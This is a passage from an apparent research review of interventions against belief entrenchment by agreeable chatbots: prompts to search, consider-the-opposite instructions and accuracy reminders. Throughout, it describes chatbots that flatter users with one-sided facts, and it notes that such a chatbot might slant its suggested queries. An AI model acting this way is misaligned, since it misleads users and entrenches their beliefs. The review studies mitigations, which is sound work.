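In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11 percent of respondents volunteered that they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. One respondent who otherwise always checks might not do so when confident that they know the subject well enough to spot a mistake. Warren and colleagues asked people whether they check answers only when the information seems obviously false, and the average response was close to neutral. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened links rated the chatbot's justification lower than people who did not. They may have opened the links because they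 already had doubts, or developed doubts after reading.

If people consult other sources because they have doubts, the woman with the traffic plan has little to prompt her. She would have to treat the smoothness of the chat as a reason to check, and neither survey reports anyone giving that reason.

### Searching about false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching made people more likely to believe false news, although media literacy campaigns usually assume that searching helps. In five experiments between 2019 and 2021, Americans read popular recent articles and rated the central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The researchers told participants who searched to find evidence from another source,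 preferably one they trusted.

The table shows how much searching changed the share of ratings that called a false or misleading article true.

| Experiment | Who was compared | Change in percentage points | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Articles less than two days old | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 | 0.12 |
| 2. Articles less than two days old | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | 0.15 |
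| 3. The articles from experiment 2, months later | The same people before and after searching | +6.6 | 0.14 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | The same people before and after searching | +6.7 | 0.14 |
| 5. Recent articles, with searches recorded | Searchers and non-searchers | +10.7 | 0.21 |

The effects are small but always in the wrong direction. In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

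The fifth experiment suggests that unreliable search results explain this. Participants installed a browser extension that saved their Google results, and the researchers graded the websites using NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100. Among searchers who got at least 10 percent of their results from unreliable sites, belief in the false article was 0.29 standard deviations higher than among non-searchers. Among those who got only very reliable sites, the difference was 0.01. People were not randomly assigned to good or bad results, so other differences between them could explain part of this pattern.

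Bad results often came from how people worded their searches. When people pasted in the article's headline or web address, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included this phrase, 63 percent returned unreliable sites, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets rarely use the full phrase, so searching for it leads to what researchers call a data void, where nearly all the available pages repeat the original claim.

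These findings should be read with some caution. In the fifth experiment, 62 percent of people who entered the search group dropped out, compared with 20 percent of the other group, although those who remained in the two groups were similar. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, and the effect was weaker for articles they most agreed were false. But Aslett and colleagues found similar effects in an extra experiment that varied the search instructions.

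Searching also raised belief in true news, by 15 points in the fifth experiment and about 2 in the second. This widened the gap between true and false articles in one experiment and narrowed it in the other. Searching seems to make many claims more believable, because some page usually repeats them. So if the woman looks up her chatbot's claims one by one, she will probably find support for them.

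Studies of online search have found mixed results. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), 183 participants judged six news items before and after searching. Their success rate rose by 69 percent for true items and fell by 16 percent for false ones. But in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 viewers rated false videos as less credible after an internet search. Their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9, or about a third of a standard deviation. The same people gave both ratings, so some of the fall may come from having more time to think.

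Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, reanalysed the search records from Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment and argued that how people search matters more than whether they do. Participants who rejected a false article had run more searches, 1.82 on average compared with 1.53, and had used fewer words from the headline in their queries. Their results also came from sites with slightly higher NewsGuard scores. However, more sceptical people may search differently, so their queries may not be why they rejected the article.

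### Queries that return the searcher's own view

The woman is checking an opinion, so she has no headline to paste. Her opinion can still shape the query, as Leung and Urminsky showed in 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and then wrote a search query. Between 9 and 34 percent of the queries leaned to one side, depending on the topic, and the lean tended to match the writer's belief, though only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). When another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

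Only 8 percent of the people who chose their own food or drink said they had worded their query to confirm what they believed. So telling people to search with an open mind may do little, because most think they already do.

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to run slanted Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, beliefs differed in the direction of the query on all six topics, with effects from d = 0.29 for crime rates to d = 1.39 for nuclear energy. For caffeine, the researchers also secretly showed everyone the same results, whichever query people thought had produced them. Beliefs then did not differ, so the content of the pages caused the change.

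Chatbot answers had similar effects. After people read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite prompts, the two groups' average beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation (d ≈ 0.5), even though the replies acknowledged the other side. Someone who switches from an agreeable chatbot to a neutral one can still get a slanted answer by asking a slanted question.

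These results suggest that people readily revise a belief once they read something different. But the participants used assigned queries and mostly had no strong views on the topics. Leung and Urminsky warn that the findings may not hold for beliefs that people resist changing. An agreeable chatbot may make such beliefs more common.

Opening a good source does not always correct a mistake either. When Theta gave a wrong answer with links, the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant, but people who opened one still answered correctly only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who opened none. Kim and colleagues also found that people were more confident in their answers when links were present, even though they usually didn't open them. Adding links could therefore make some users more certain without giving them any new evidence.

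### Broader results

A neutral query should help if slanted queries are the problem. Leung and Urminsky had 751 people rate the health effects of caffeine before and after a Google search. Half used their own query and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". On average, two people who started one point apart ended up 0.64 points apart if they used their own queries and 0.55 points apart if they used the neutral one. Beliefs drew closer in both groups, though some of this probably reflects random variation in the ratings. On this topic, narrow searches seem to have slowed the correction of beliefs rather than made them more extreme.

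In a study of 130 people, a second search did not help. Their final beliefs were tied to their starting beliefs at least as closely after two searches as after one.

A short prompt did better. Before searching for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, some people considered how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite query. After the search, the beliefs of the two search groups differed by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.67 points among people who got the question only after rating their beliefs. The prompt removed nearly half of the difference, but the researchers had created that difference only minutes earlier.

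Leung and Urminsky also broadened the results without asking users to do anything. In one study with 193 people, a search engine alternated results for the user's own query with results for a balanced one, and average beliefs about caffeine became more positive. In another, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities, and it gave either the most relevant answer or one that covered several perspectives. People who got the broader answer were more positive about ageing (an average rating of 3.98 versus 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

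That is encouraging for chatbot designers, but it is only indirect evidence about entrenchment. Leung and Urminsky compared group averages, which can rise without the most certain people changing their minds. They also instructed the narrow version of the chatbot to be relevant and accurate rather than to flatter anyone.

### How a few checkers affect the average

Because only some users check, a prompt's average effect is much smaller than its effect on the people who follow it. Suppose that 12 percent of users check because of the prompt, and that checking lowers a checker's belief by d = 0.3. The average effect across everyone who saw the prompt is

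0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036

If the chatbot had raised belief by d = 0.5, the prompt to seek outside sources would have undone about 7 percent of that increase. An experiment would need roughly 12,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so one of ordinary size would probably miss it.

The 12 percent comes from the click rate on ChatGPT, where the students clicked without a prompt, so only additional checking counts as an effect of the prompt. If the prompt raised the rate from 12 to 20 percent, the average effect would be 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024.

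This assumes that every search turns up something contrary. Suppose instead that some searches confirm the belief and strengthen it by 0.3. If c is the share of searches that confirm, the average reduction in belief is

share who check × 0.3 × (1 − 2c)

| Searches that confirm the belief | Average reduction if 12% check | Average reduction if 50% check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.018 | 0.075 |
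| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.018 | −0.075 |

If confirming and contrary searches change belief by the same amount, the prompt strengthens the belief on average once more than half of searches confirm it, and getting more people to check strengthens it further. If a confirming search had only half the effect of a contrary one, that threshold would be two-thirds.

None of these studies measured c for people who had just finished chatting with an agreeable AI. A search that confirms the belief would count as a backfire if its query filtered out the towns where the plan failed, but not if it found good independent evidence.

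### What a better prompt would specify

A better prompt would also specify what to search for. The evidence suggests telling people to use a neutral query, consult a particular kind of source and look for the strongest contrary case. Researchers have tested some of these instructions.

| Part of the prompt | What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use a neutral query | Leung and Urminsky supplied one | Starting beliefs mattered somewhat less |
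| First consider what the opposite query would have shown | Leung and Urminsky asked this before a search | The effect of a slanted query fell by nearly half |
| Use a source you trust | Aslett and colleagues included this in their instructions | Belief in false news still rose |
| Use a named kind of source | Not tested in these studies | Unknown |
| Find the strongest contrary case | Not tested as an instruction, though Leung and Urminsky assigned one-sided queries | Beliefs moved towards whatever the results supported |

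Elsweiler and colleagues tested four other search tips with 200 people, who each judged one misleading article. Each tip, shown in red beside the search results, described something successful searchers had done: used their own words, read the article's first paragraph in full, read all the results before writing a query, or searched more than once. None of the tips detectably improved the quality of the results people got. Without a tip, 60 percent of people recognised the article as misleading, compared with 78 percent of those given the tip about reading all the results and between 51 and 57 percent of those given the others. Each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance, so the 78 percent figure could easily be luck.

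Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that people ignored the tips because they thought they didn't need them. A prompt that supplies the query would partly avoid this problem, since the user only has to click it. In another small study by Leung and Urminsky, 84 percent of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

For the woman with the traffic plan, such a prompt might read: "Search for 'effects of car-free town centres on shops'. Look for a study by a university or a council with no stake in the result, then find the best-documented town where trade fell." This is much more specific than "check other sources", and the last step directs her to evidence the chatbot left out. The prompt as a whole is untested. The chatbot would presumably also have to write a new one for each topic, and an agreeable chatbot might slant the query it suggests.

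## Asking people to consider the opposite

People who think of reasons why they might be wrong usually move partway back from a one-sided judgement. In the experiment that most resembles entrenchment, this undid about a third of a belief that one-sided evidence had produced. Asking for too many reasons can have the opposite effect, because people who struggle to fill a long list may conclude that their first view was right. No published experiment appears to have asked people to consider the opposite just after they talked to an agreeable chatbot.

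### Why asking for fairness did less

In the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues, people who imagined each study coming out the other way judged the evidence with less bias than people who only tried to be fair. A second experiment had the same result when people tested a first impression of someone's personality, which people often do badly because they look mainly for signs that the impression is right.

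Lord and colleagues attribute the result to a failure to think of other possibilities, which fits it better than the idea that participants were trying to please the experimenters. A request to be fair makes the desired answer more obvious, so if participants had been trying to please, it should have worked better than asking them to consider the opposite. Someone who overlooks a flaw in a study because its conclusion seems right will not necessarily find the flaw by trying harder to be fair, but imagining the opposite conclusion gives them a reason to look for it.

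Lord and colleagues reduced bias both by instructing people to consider the opposite and by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. A chatbot's designers could in principle do something similar through the wording of its replies, without asking the user to do anything.

These participants had studies from both sides, whereas an agreeable chatbot may have left one side out. The woman with the traffic plan could still follow the instruction by asking whether she would have accepted such a brief account of a town if it had said that trade fell there. If not, she should give the favourable account less weight too. But she would not learn about the towns where trade did fall by asking this.

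### Reasons as a counterweight

Many other researchers have asked people for reasons against a judgement, rather than asking them to reassess evidence. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) used this method against anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to end up close to whatever number a person considered first. An experimenter posing as a customer took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, then asked what they thought it was worth. For half of them, before they answered, he mentioned that a friend found his figure too high (or too low) and asked, "What would you say argues against this price?"

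| Customer's figure | Average estimate, no reasons requested | Average estimate after giving reasons against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference between estimates | 1,043 | 347 |

The question removed two-thirds of the difference, but each of the four groups had only 15 people, so the true figure could be quite different. The result is still notable because anchoring is hard to reduce by other means. Mussweiler and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither offering a prize for the best estimate nor warning people about the bias and its direction reduced it. They suggest that people need to know how large a bias is to correct for it directly, but not to look for contrary reasons. If that applies to chatbots, asking users to consider the opposite could help those who don't know how strongly a chatbot has slanted its replies.

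A second, smaller experiment suggests that listing reasons may shift people's estimates without making them less influenced by an initial figure. Thirty-one students estimated political probabilities, such as the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, after considering a figure of 20 or 80 percent that they believed was random. Before estimating, some listed three reasons why the event would happen and others listed three reasons why it would not. Reasons in favour raised estimates by about half a standard deviation, and reasons against lowered them by about as much. But estimates were still higher after the 80 percent figure than after the 20 percent figure, and the difference did not shrink significantly.

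So the anchor still affected people's judgements, and the reasons had a separate effect. On this account, considering the opposite offsets the anchor's influence without removing it. It can also overcorrect, and Mussweiler and colleagues note that it may distort a judgement that was accurate to begin with. A vague prompt to "think it over" could strengthen the user's belief if they respond by listing more reasons in favour of it.

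In more recent work on anchoring, considering the opposite has had modest effects. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a company's supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered some of their ratings (d of about 0.3) and left others unchanged. It also lowered the stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5 to 68.2 percent.

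### Any plausible alternative will do

Merely explaining why something might happen makes people think it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an early study in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have contributed to the Peace Corps. They thought the event more likely afterward, even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week later. This could be one way an agreeable chat entrenches a belief, since users often spend it explaining why their view makes sense.

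In three experiments, Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second outcome corrected this, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first. People who had explained two outcomes then thought of others unprompted, which suggests that the second explanation made them realise the matter was less predictable than it had seemed.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes an experiment in which people explained how a taste for risk might affect success as a firefighter. Explaining two possible relationships helped them judge the evidence they had seen more accurately, but in a follow-up it didn't help when the second relationship seemed implausible.

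Asking the woman to imagine that the closure ruins every shop in town might therefore achieve little. She may more easily take seriously the possibility that trade falls for a year and then recovers, or that trade depends on whether the buses improve. She could also imagine what a particular kind of person would say. Axt and To report that people made better numerical estimates when they averaged their first guess with the guess of an imagined person who disagreed with them. Imagining someone who agreed helped less.

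### Undoing a belief built on one-sided evidence

The closest parallel to entrenchment is an experiment in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023). The researchers asked people whether firefighters who take risks are better or worse at their jobs, showed them an invented research summary and two invented case studies in which risk-takers did better, and then told them that all of it was made up. Of 366 participants, 251 had moved towards the invented conclusion and had not fully moved back after the retraction.

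These 251 people then each did one of four tasks. Some wrote at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion, with one example to help them. Others read three such arguments, read about why beliefs outlive their evidence, or filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Because Siebert and Siebert measured opinions before and after, we can estimate the share undone, using people's starting opinions as the baseline N.

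| Task after the retraction | People | Remaining shift on a seven-point scale | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questionnaire | 65 | 1.19 | 0% |
| Writing three arguments for the opposite | 61 | 0.78 | 34% |
| Reading about the bias, with an example | 65 | 0.76 | 36% |
| Reading three arguments for the opposite | 60 | −0.12 | 110% |

Writing counterarguments had an effect of d = 0.43 compared with the questionnaire. The confidence interval for the difference implies that it undid between about 7 and 63 percent of the strengthening. Reading ready-made arguments was much more effective (d = 1.36) and took less effort. A chatbot could also supply these arguments. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 59 percent of people who talked to an opposing chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those who talked to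 a balanced one.

The 34 percent figure may be too optimistic for chatbot users. Participants already knew that the evidence was fake, and most probably cared little about firefighters' attitudes to risk. An agreeable chatbot may select only true facts, which nobody will retract, and the user may have held the opinion for years. On the other hand, the analysis included only participants who still held some of the belief after the retraction, so it excluded those who gave it up most easily.

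### When ten reasons are worse than two

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that asking people for ten reasons can work less well than asking for a few. Their experiments tested hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows how it turned out. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some then learned who had won and listed two or ten ways the other side could have won.

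In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the winner's victory had been. Those who knew the result were asked to ignore it. Treating the effect of knowing the result like the effect of an agreeable chat gives these figures:

| What students knew and did | Estimated chance of the winner's victory | Share undone |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48.3% | |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58.2% | 0% |
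| Knew the result, asked for two alternatives | 54.3% | 39% |
| Knew the result, asked for ten alternatives | 68.0% | −99% |

Asking students for ten alternatives roughly doubled the bias. Asking for two appeared to reduce it, but the effect was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 20 students in each group. An earlier experiment with 56 students had a similar result. Those who listed two alternatives put the other side's chance of winning at 45 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for those asked for ten.

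Students asked for ten alternatives produced more than those asked for two, nearly nine on average in the second experiment, but they also found the task harder. Their median difficulty rating was 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for students asked for two. The harder students found the task, the more likely they thought the actual result had been. Sanna and colleagues conclude that when people struggle to think of other outcomes, they infer that there can't be many.

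Two related papers support this explanation. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* found the same backfire in people who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives, which presumably made the thinking feel harder. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing twelve increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty of the task on their own lack of knowledge.

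In the car experiment, by contrast, experts who gave more reasons against the high price tended to give lower estimates. The results probably differ because nobody set these experts a target number of reasons. They stopped when they ran out, after an average of one to three, so they had little cause to notice how many they could not think of. A sensible prompt would therefore ask for one or two reasons, or for whatever comes to mind.

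### Lasting effects need more than one line

The experiments described so far mostly measured judgements soon after the instruction, so they give little evidence of how long its effect lasts. The systematic review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* notes that most studies of longer training also test people just afterwards, and on the same type of task they practised.

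The main exceptions involve much more than a single instruction. In 2015, the psychologist Carey Morewedge and colleagues published tests of videos and interactive games meant to reduce several biases. The games led players into biased judgements, then gave them feedback on how biased they had been. Sellier and colleagues (2019) attribute the games' large effects to this personal feedback and to practice with several kinds of problem. Business students who had received the training did better afterwards on a case study that tends to lead people to confirm their first hypothesis. Axt and To report that another game with feedback reduced bias over the long term.

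Axt and To nevertheless describe the evidence on training as mixed. Weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right, are very accurate about the chance of rain. But in one study they were more overconfident than university students on general knowledge questions. Feedback had apparently improved only their judgement of the weather.

A consider-the-opposite line under a chatbot's reply gives the reader no practice or feedback. The woman may never learn whether she was too certain about the traffic plan, because the council may reject it or change the bus routes in the same year. We therefore can't infer much from the results from games about how long the effect of such a line would last.

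### After an agreeable chat

An agreeable chat may make contrary reasons harder to think of. This is an inference from the experiments on anchoring and hindsight, and nobody seems to have tested it. Mussweiler and colleagues argue that an anchor influences people by bringing to mind knowledge that fits it. An agreeable chatbot goes further by supplying facts that fit the user's belief, and one-sided facts were what made political views more extreme in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

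After her chat, the woman can easily recall three towns where trade held up, but she may not know of any where it fell. The mechanics who argued against a price had at least five years' experience to draw on, while she has read one article and talked to a neighbour. She might find it hard to give even two reasons against her view, and she could take that difficulty as further evidence that she is right.

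If so, the wording of the prompt matters. People who blamed their own ignorance for the difficulty did not show the backfire, so a prompt might say, "This chat mostly gave you reasons in favour, so reasons against may be harder to think of." The prompt could also ask her what the chatbot would have told someone who opposed the plan. She could answer without knowing of a town that is a counterexample, but she would have to suspect that the chatbot agrees with everyone.

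Existing experiments don't settle whether considering the opposite undoes beliefs strengthened by agreeable AI. Conlon and Schwardmann moved their participants straight from the chat to the final decision, without asking them to reconsider. *AI assessment changes human behavior* used a full consider-the-opposite instruction in an experiment with 2,321 people. But the instruction was to question their expectations about what an algorithm is good at when it assesses candidates, not an opinion they had discussed with an AI.

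### Counterarguments to an AI's advice

Researchers have come closer with AI systems that recommend an answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, could change their answer, and then learned the correct one. After each problem, they rated how much they trusted the AI.

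Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the AI's explanations with trust. When trust was high, the AI explained why its advice might be wrong, and when trust was low, it gave an explanation supporting its advice. This reduced inappropriate reliance, meaning accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, by up to 38 percent. Simply making people pause also reduced their acceptance of wrong advice.

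The timing is relevant to agreeable chatbots, which users tend to see as unbiased. But 38 percent is the best result from several comparisons with only 20 to 30 people per group, and it includes the benefit of supporting explanations. The system also relied on people reporting their trust, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict it well from their behavior. Unlike people discussing politics or a quarrel, participants learned the correct answer every time.

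In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 participants four difficult questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, chatted with an AI that they knew was right most of the time, and answered again. Before the chat, half of them also read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers.

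The conversation typically multiplied the odds people gave to the AI's preferred answer by about five if they had not read the arguments, and by about three if they had. Reading the arguments therefore made people less inclined to follow the AI. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read them were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better (73 percent compared with 69 percent).

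The participants who read both arguments were also worse calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were further from the truth. Recchia and colleagues explain that the AI was right on three questions out of four, so people who trusted it were usually right to be confident. The chatbot had no instructions to flatter anyone, and the questions had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to an agreeable chat about an opinion. But a prompt that appears after every chat could similarly make users with well-supported views less certain than their evidence justifies.

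## Reminding people to think about accuracy

Short reminders about accuracy make people slightly less willing to share false headlines. The effect is smaller on real social media than in surveys, and it probably lasts only if the reminders are repeated. Reminders are unlikely to work well on beliefs that an agreeable chatbot has strengthened, because they can only bring out doubts a person already has. None of the experiments below tested them on people who had just talked with an agreeable chatbot.

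### Why a reminder should work

People might share a false story because they believe it, because they don't care whether it is true, or because they don't stop to consider whether it is. Pennycook and Rand think inattention explains a good deal of this sharing. Social media gives people other things to think about, such as how their friends will react.

A simplified version of this account makes a clear prediction. Suppose a story appeals to everyone who sees it, and people hold back only if they think about accuracy and judge the story false. If a is the share of people who think about accuracy and b is the share who would judge the story true, the share who pass it on is

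1 − a × (1 − b)

Suppose a reminder raises a by ten percentage points. Sharing then falls by nine points for a story that 10 percent of people would believe, by one point for a story that 90 percent would believe, and not at all for a story that everyone would believe. The reminder contains no information about the story, so b stays the same.

Pennycook and Rand's data fit this prediction. For 15 experiments, they had separate ratings of how accurate each of the 357 headlines seemed. The less accurate a headline seemed, the more a reminder reduced sharing of it, with an average correlation of 0.77.

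Other researchers put more weight on motives. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) point out that people sometimes share stories they know are false because they find them entertaining or expect social rewards. They also cite an analysis in which partisan motives explained sharing best. But Pennycook and Rand found that reminders worked slightly better on headlines that favoured a participant's own party, which is hard to explain if partisans don't care whether such headlines are true.

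### The standard experiment

In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues tested a typical reminder on 855 Americans. Half of them first saw a headline unrelated to the pandemic and answered the question "To the best of your knowledge, is the above headline accurate?" Everyone then saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19, laid out like Facebook posts, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. The question widened the gap in sharing ratings between true and false headlines by 3.9 points on a hundred-point scale.

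Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 such experiments from their own group, with 26,863 participants. Reminders lowered intentions to share false headlines by 10 percent relative to the control group, or 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. Intentions to share true headlines did not change significantly. The pool included every eligible experiment the group ran between 2017 and 2020, 11 of them unpublished, so disappointing results were not left out. The analysis can't show whether other teams would get the same result.

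Combining several reminders seemed to work better than using one. Rating one headline reduced intentions to share false news by 8.2 percent, while combining that task with further reminders reduced them by 16.5 percent. These figures come from different sets of experiments, so the comparison is rough.

Reminders also work only if people pay attention. In the eight experiments that checked attention, a third of participants failed most of the checks, and reminders had no detectable effect on this group. A line under a chatbot's reply would be easier to miss than these reminders, which people were shown while taking a survey.

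### Trials on Facebook and Twitter

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two field trials that measured what people actually shared. In the Facebook trial, a team at Meta replaced about three ordinary adverts per person over three weeks with accuracy reminders. These were tips for thinking critically, a nine-second video, or a poll asking how important accuracy is. The team then counted how many people shared any post that fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's software had flagged as misinformation.

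On Twitter, academic researchers showed users about three reminders a day for at least eight days, and mostly counted retweets that linked to low-quality news sites.

| Trial | People | Relative change in sharing | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, everyone, next hour | 33,043,471 | −1.8% | −0.0038 percentage points |
| Facebook, recent sharers of misinformation, next hour | About 2.1 million | −2.6% | −0.057 percentage points |
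| Facebook, recent sharers, full three weeks | About 2.1 million | Not significant | −0.020 percentage points (interval −0.059 to +0.019) |
| Twitter, recent sharers | 75,763 | −3.7% | Relative figure only |
| Twitter, people who had not shared recently | 81,290 | +1.6%, not significant | Relative figure only |

The Facebook effect is tiny in absolute terms. In the hour after the first reminder, about one fewer person shared misinformation for every 26,000 users, or one for every 1,750 recent sharers. (One passage in the paper implies figures ten times smaller, but the margins of error fit the figures given here.) Most people were not going to share misinformation in that hour anyway, so a reminder could prevent little.

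On Twitter, only about 60 percent of the people assigned to see reminders saw any. Lin and Pennycook estimate that sharing fell by 6.3 percent among those who did. But the proportion of people's tweets that were low quality did not change significantly. There was also no significant effect when all four Twitter experiments were pooled, including the one whose participants had shared less recently.

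Lin and Pennycook argue that even small reductions in sharing false stories can matter, because each person who doesn't share one spares their followers from seeing it and passing it on. That is a reasonable case for using reminders on social media, but a weaker one for using them in chatbots, since someone who becomes too certain in a private conversation may never share anything.

### Weaker results from other teams

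Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the COVID-19 experiment and found no significant effect among their first 701 participants. They then recruited more, as their plan required, for a total of 1,583. In this full sample, the reminder widened the gap between true and false headlines by 1.5 points, compared with 3.9 in the original. They did not adjust the significance test for looking at the data twice, so the evidence for even this small effect is a little weaker than its p-value of 0.017 suggests. One reason for the smaller effect may be that the control group was already better at telling true headlines from false ones, perhaps because the pandemic had gone on longer.

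*Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation* (Porter, Wood and colleagues, 2024) found that an accuracy nudge did not significantly reduce willingness to share false posts. Its third experiment had 4,900 participants, some of whom rated the accuracy of two posts before seeing 16 others. Three of the 16 were false, and most were harmless viral posts, such as a Peanuts cartoon. The nudge changed willingness to share the false posts by −0.06 on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.06. Pennycook and Rand's average effect would be about −0.17 on the same scale, which is just inside that interval, so the two results are compatible.

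Participants in the control group also said they were unusually willing to share the false posts, averaging 4.03 out of 6, compared with the equivalent of 2.7 in Pennycook and Rand's control groups. People who say they would share almost anything may be answering carelessly, and a reminder is unlikely to help them.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether reminders work for Republicans. Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the parties was not significant. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study that found no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters. Researchers on both sides then jointly analyzed 21 experiments with 27,828 people in Martel and colleagues' *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024). Reminders improved what Republicans and conservatives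 were willing to share in all 70 versions of the analysis, although the effect of one type of reminder, rating a single headline, depended on party.

### How long a reminder works

Pennycook and Rand found no significant decay over successive headlines, while van der Linden and colleagues write that in the replication the effect appeared to wear off after several headlines. The results were similar, however, because neither team found a statistically significant decline and their p-values were almost the same (0.062 and 0.052). Both tested whether the effect shrank as people worked through 20 to 30 headlines, which takes minutes.

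Pennycook and Rand had far more data on how the effect changes, from 10,236 people. In their experiments, the reminder widened the gap between true and false headlines by 6.5 points for the first four headlines and by 4.5 points for the rest. The effect probably drops early on, but most of it lasts to the end of the list. Roozenbeek and colleagues called their analysis exploratory, and with a total effect of only 1.5 points, they had little chance of measuring how it changed.

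Neither analysis shows what happens the next day. The field trials come closer, and one pair of experiments tested beliefs after a delay.

| Evidence | What researchers measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand | Sharing intentions, by position in a list | 20 to 30 headlines | Small early drop, then steady |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues | Sharing intentions, by position in a list | 30 headlines | Possibly strongest for the first few |
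| Earlier Twitter trial cited by van der Linden and colleagues | Quality of news shared after one message | 24 hours | Improved |
| Lin and Pennycook, Facebook | Sharing in the hour after the first reminder, and over three weeks with about three reminders | One hour and three weeks | Fell in the first hour, no detectable change over three weeks |
| Lin and Pennycook, Twitter | Sharing with about three reminders a day | 8 to 22 days | No sign of weakening while reminders continued |
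| Chae, Groeling and Song | Belief after a fact-check, with later reminders | Up to two weeks | Reminders helped the correction last |

Lin and Pennycook conclude that a single reminder probably has little effect after the browsing session in which a person sees it. Their Twitter campaign rotated 50 different videos so that users would not learn to ignore them. A chatbot that shows the same sentence under every reply doesn't vary its reminder, and van der Linden and colleagues note that nudges appear to weaken as people see them more often.

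Chae, Groeling and Song (2025) tested belief after a delay in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, which reports two experiments with 6,983 people in total. In the first, participants read fact-checks of political claims and rated their belief in the claims immediately and again two weeks later. The corrections worked at first, but most of the benefit faded within two weeks. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the effect of a fact-check weakened after five to seven days, and accuracy reminders helped it last for up to two weeks.

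Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) offers the explanation that people had not necessarily forgotten the correction, but it was no longer "top of mind". A reminder could bring it back to mind because they had already seen it in a fact-check. These experiments therefore show that a nudge can help preserve a change of belief, but not that it can produce one.

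### From sharing to belief

Most of this research measures what people share. Pennycook and Rand excluded experiments in which participants rated the accuracy of every headline, because answering those questions greatly changes what people intend to share. We therefore cannot tell from their 20 experiments whether a reminder changes what anyone believes.

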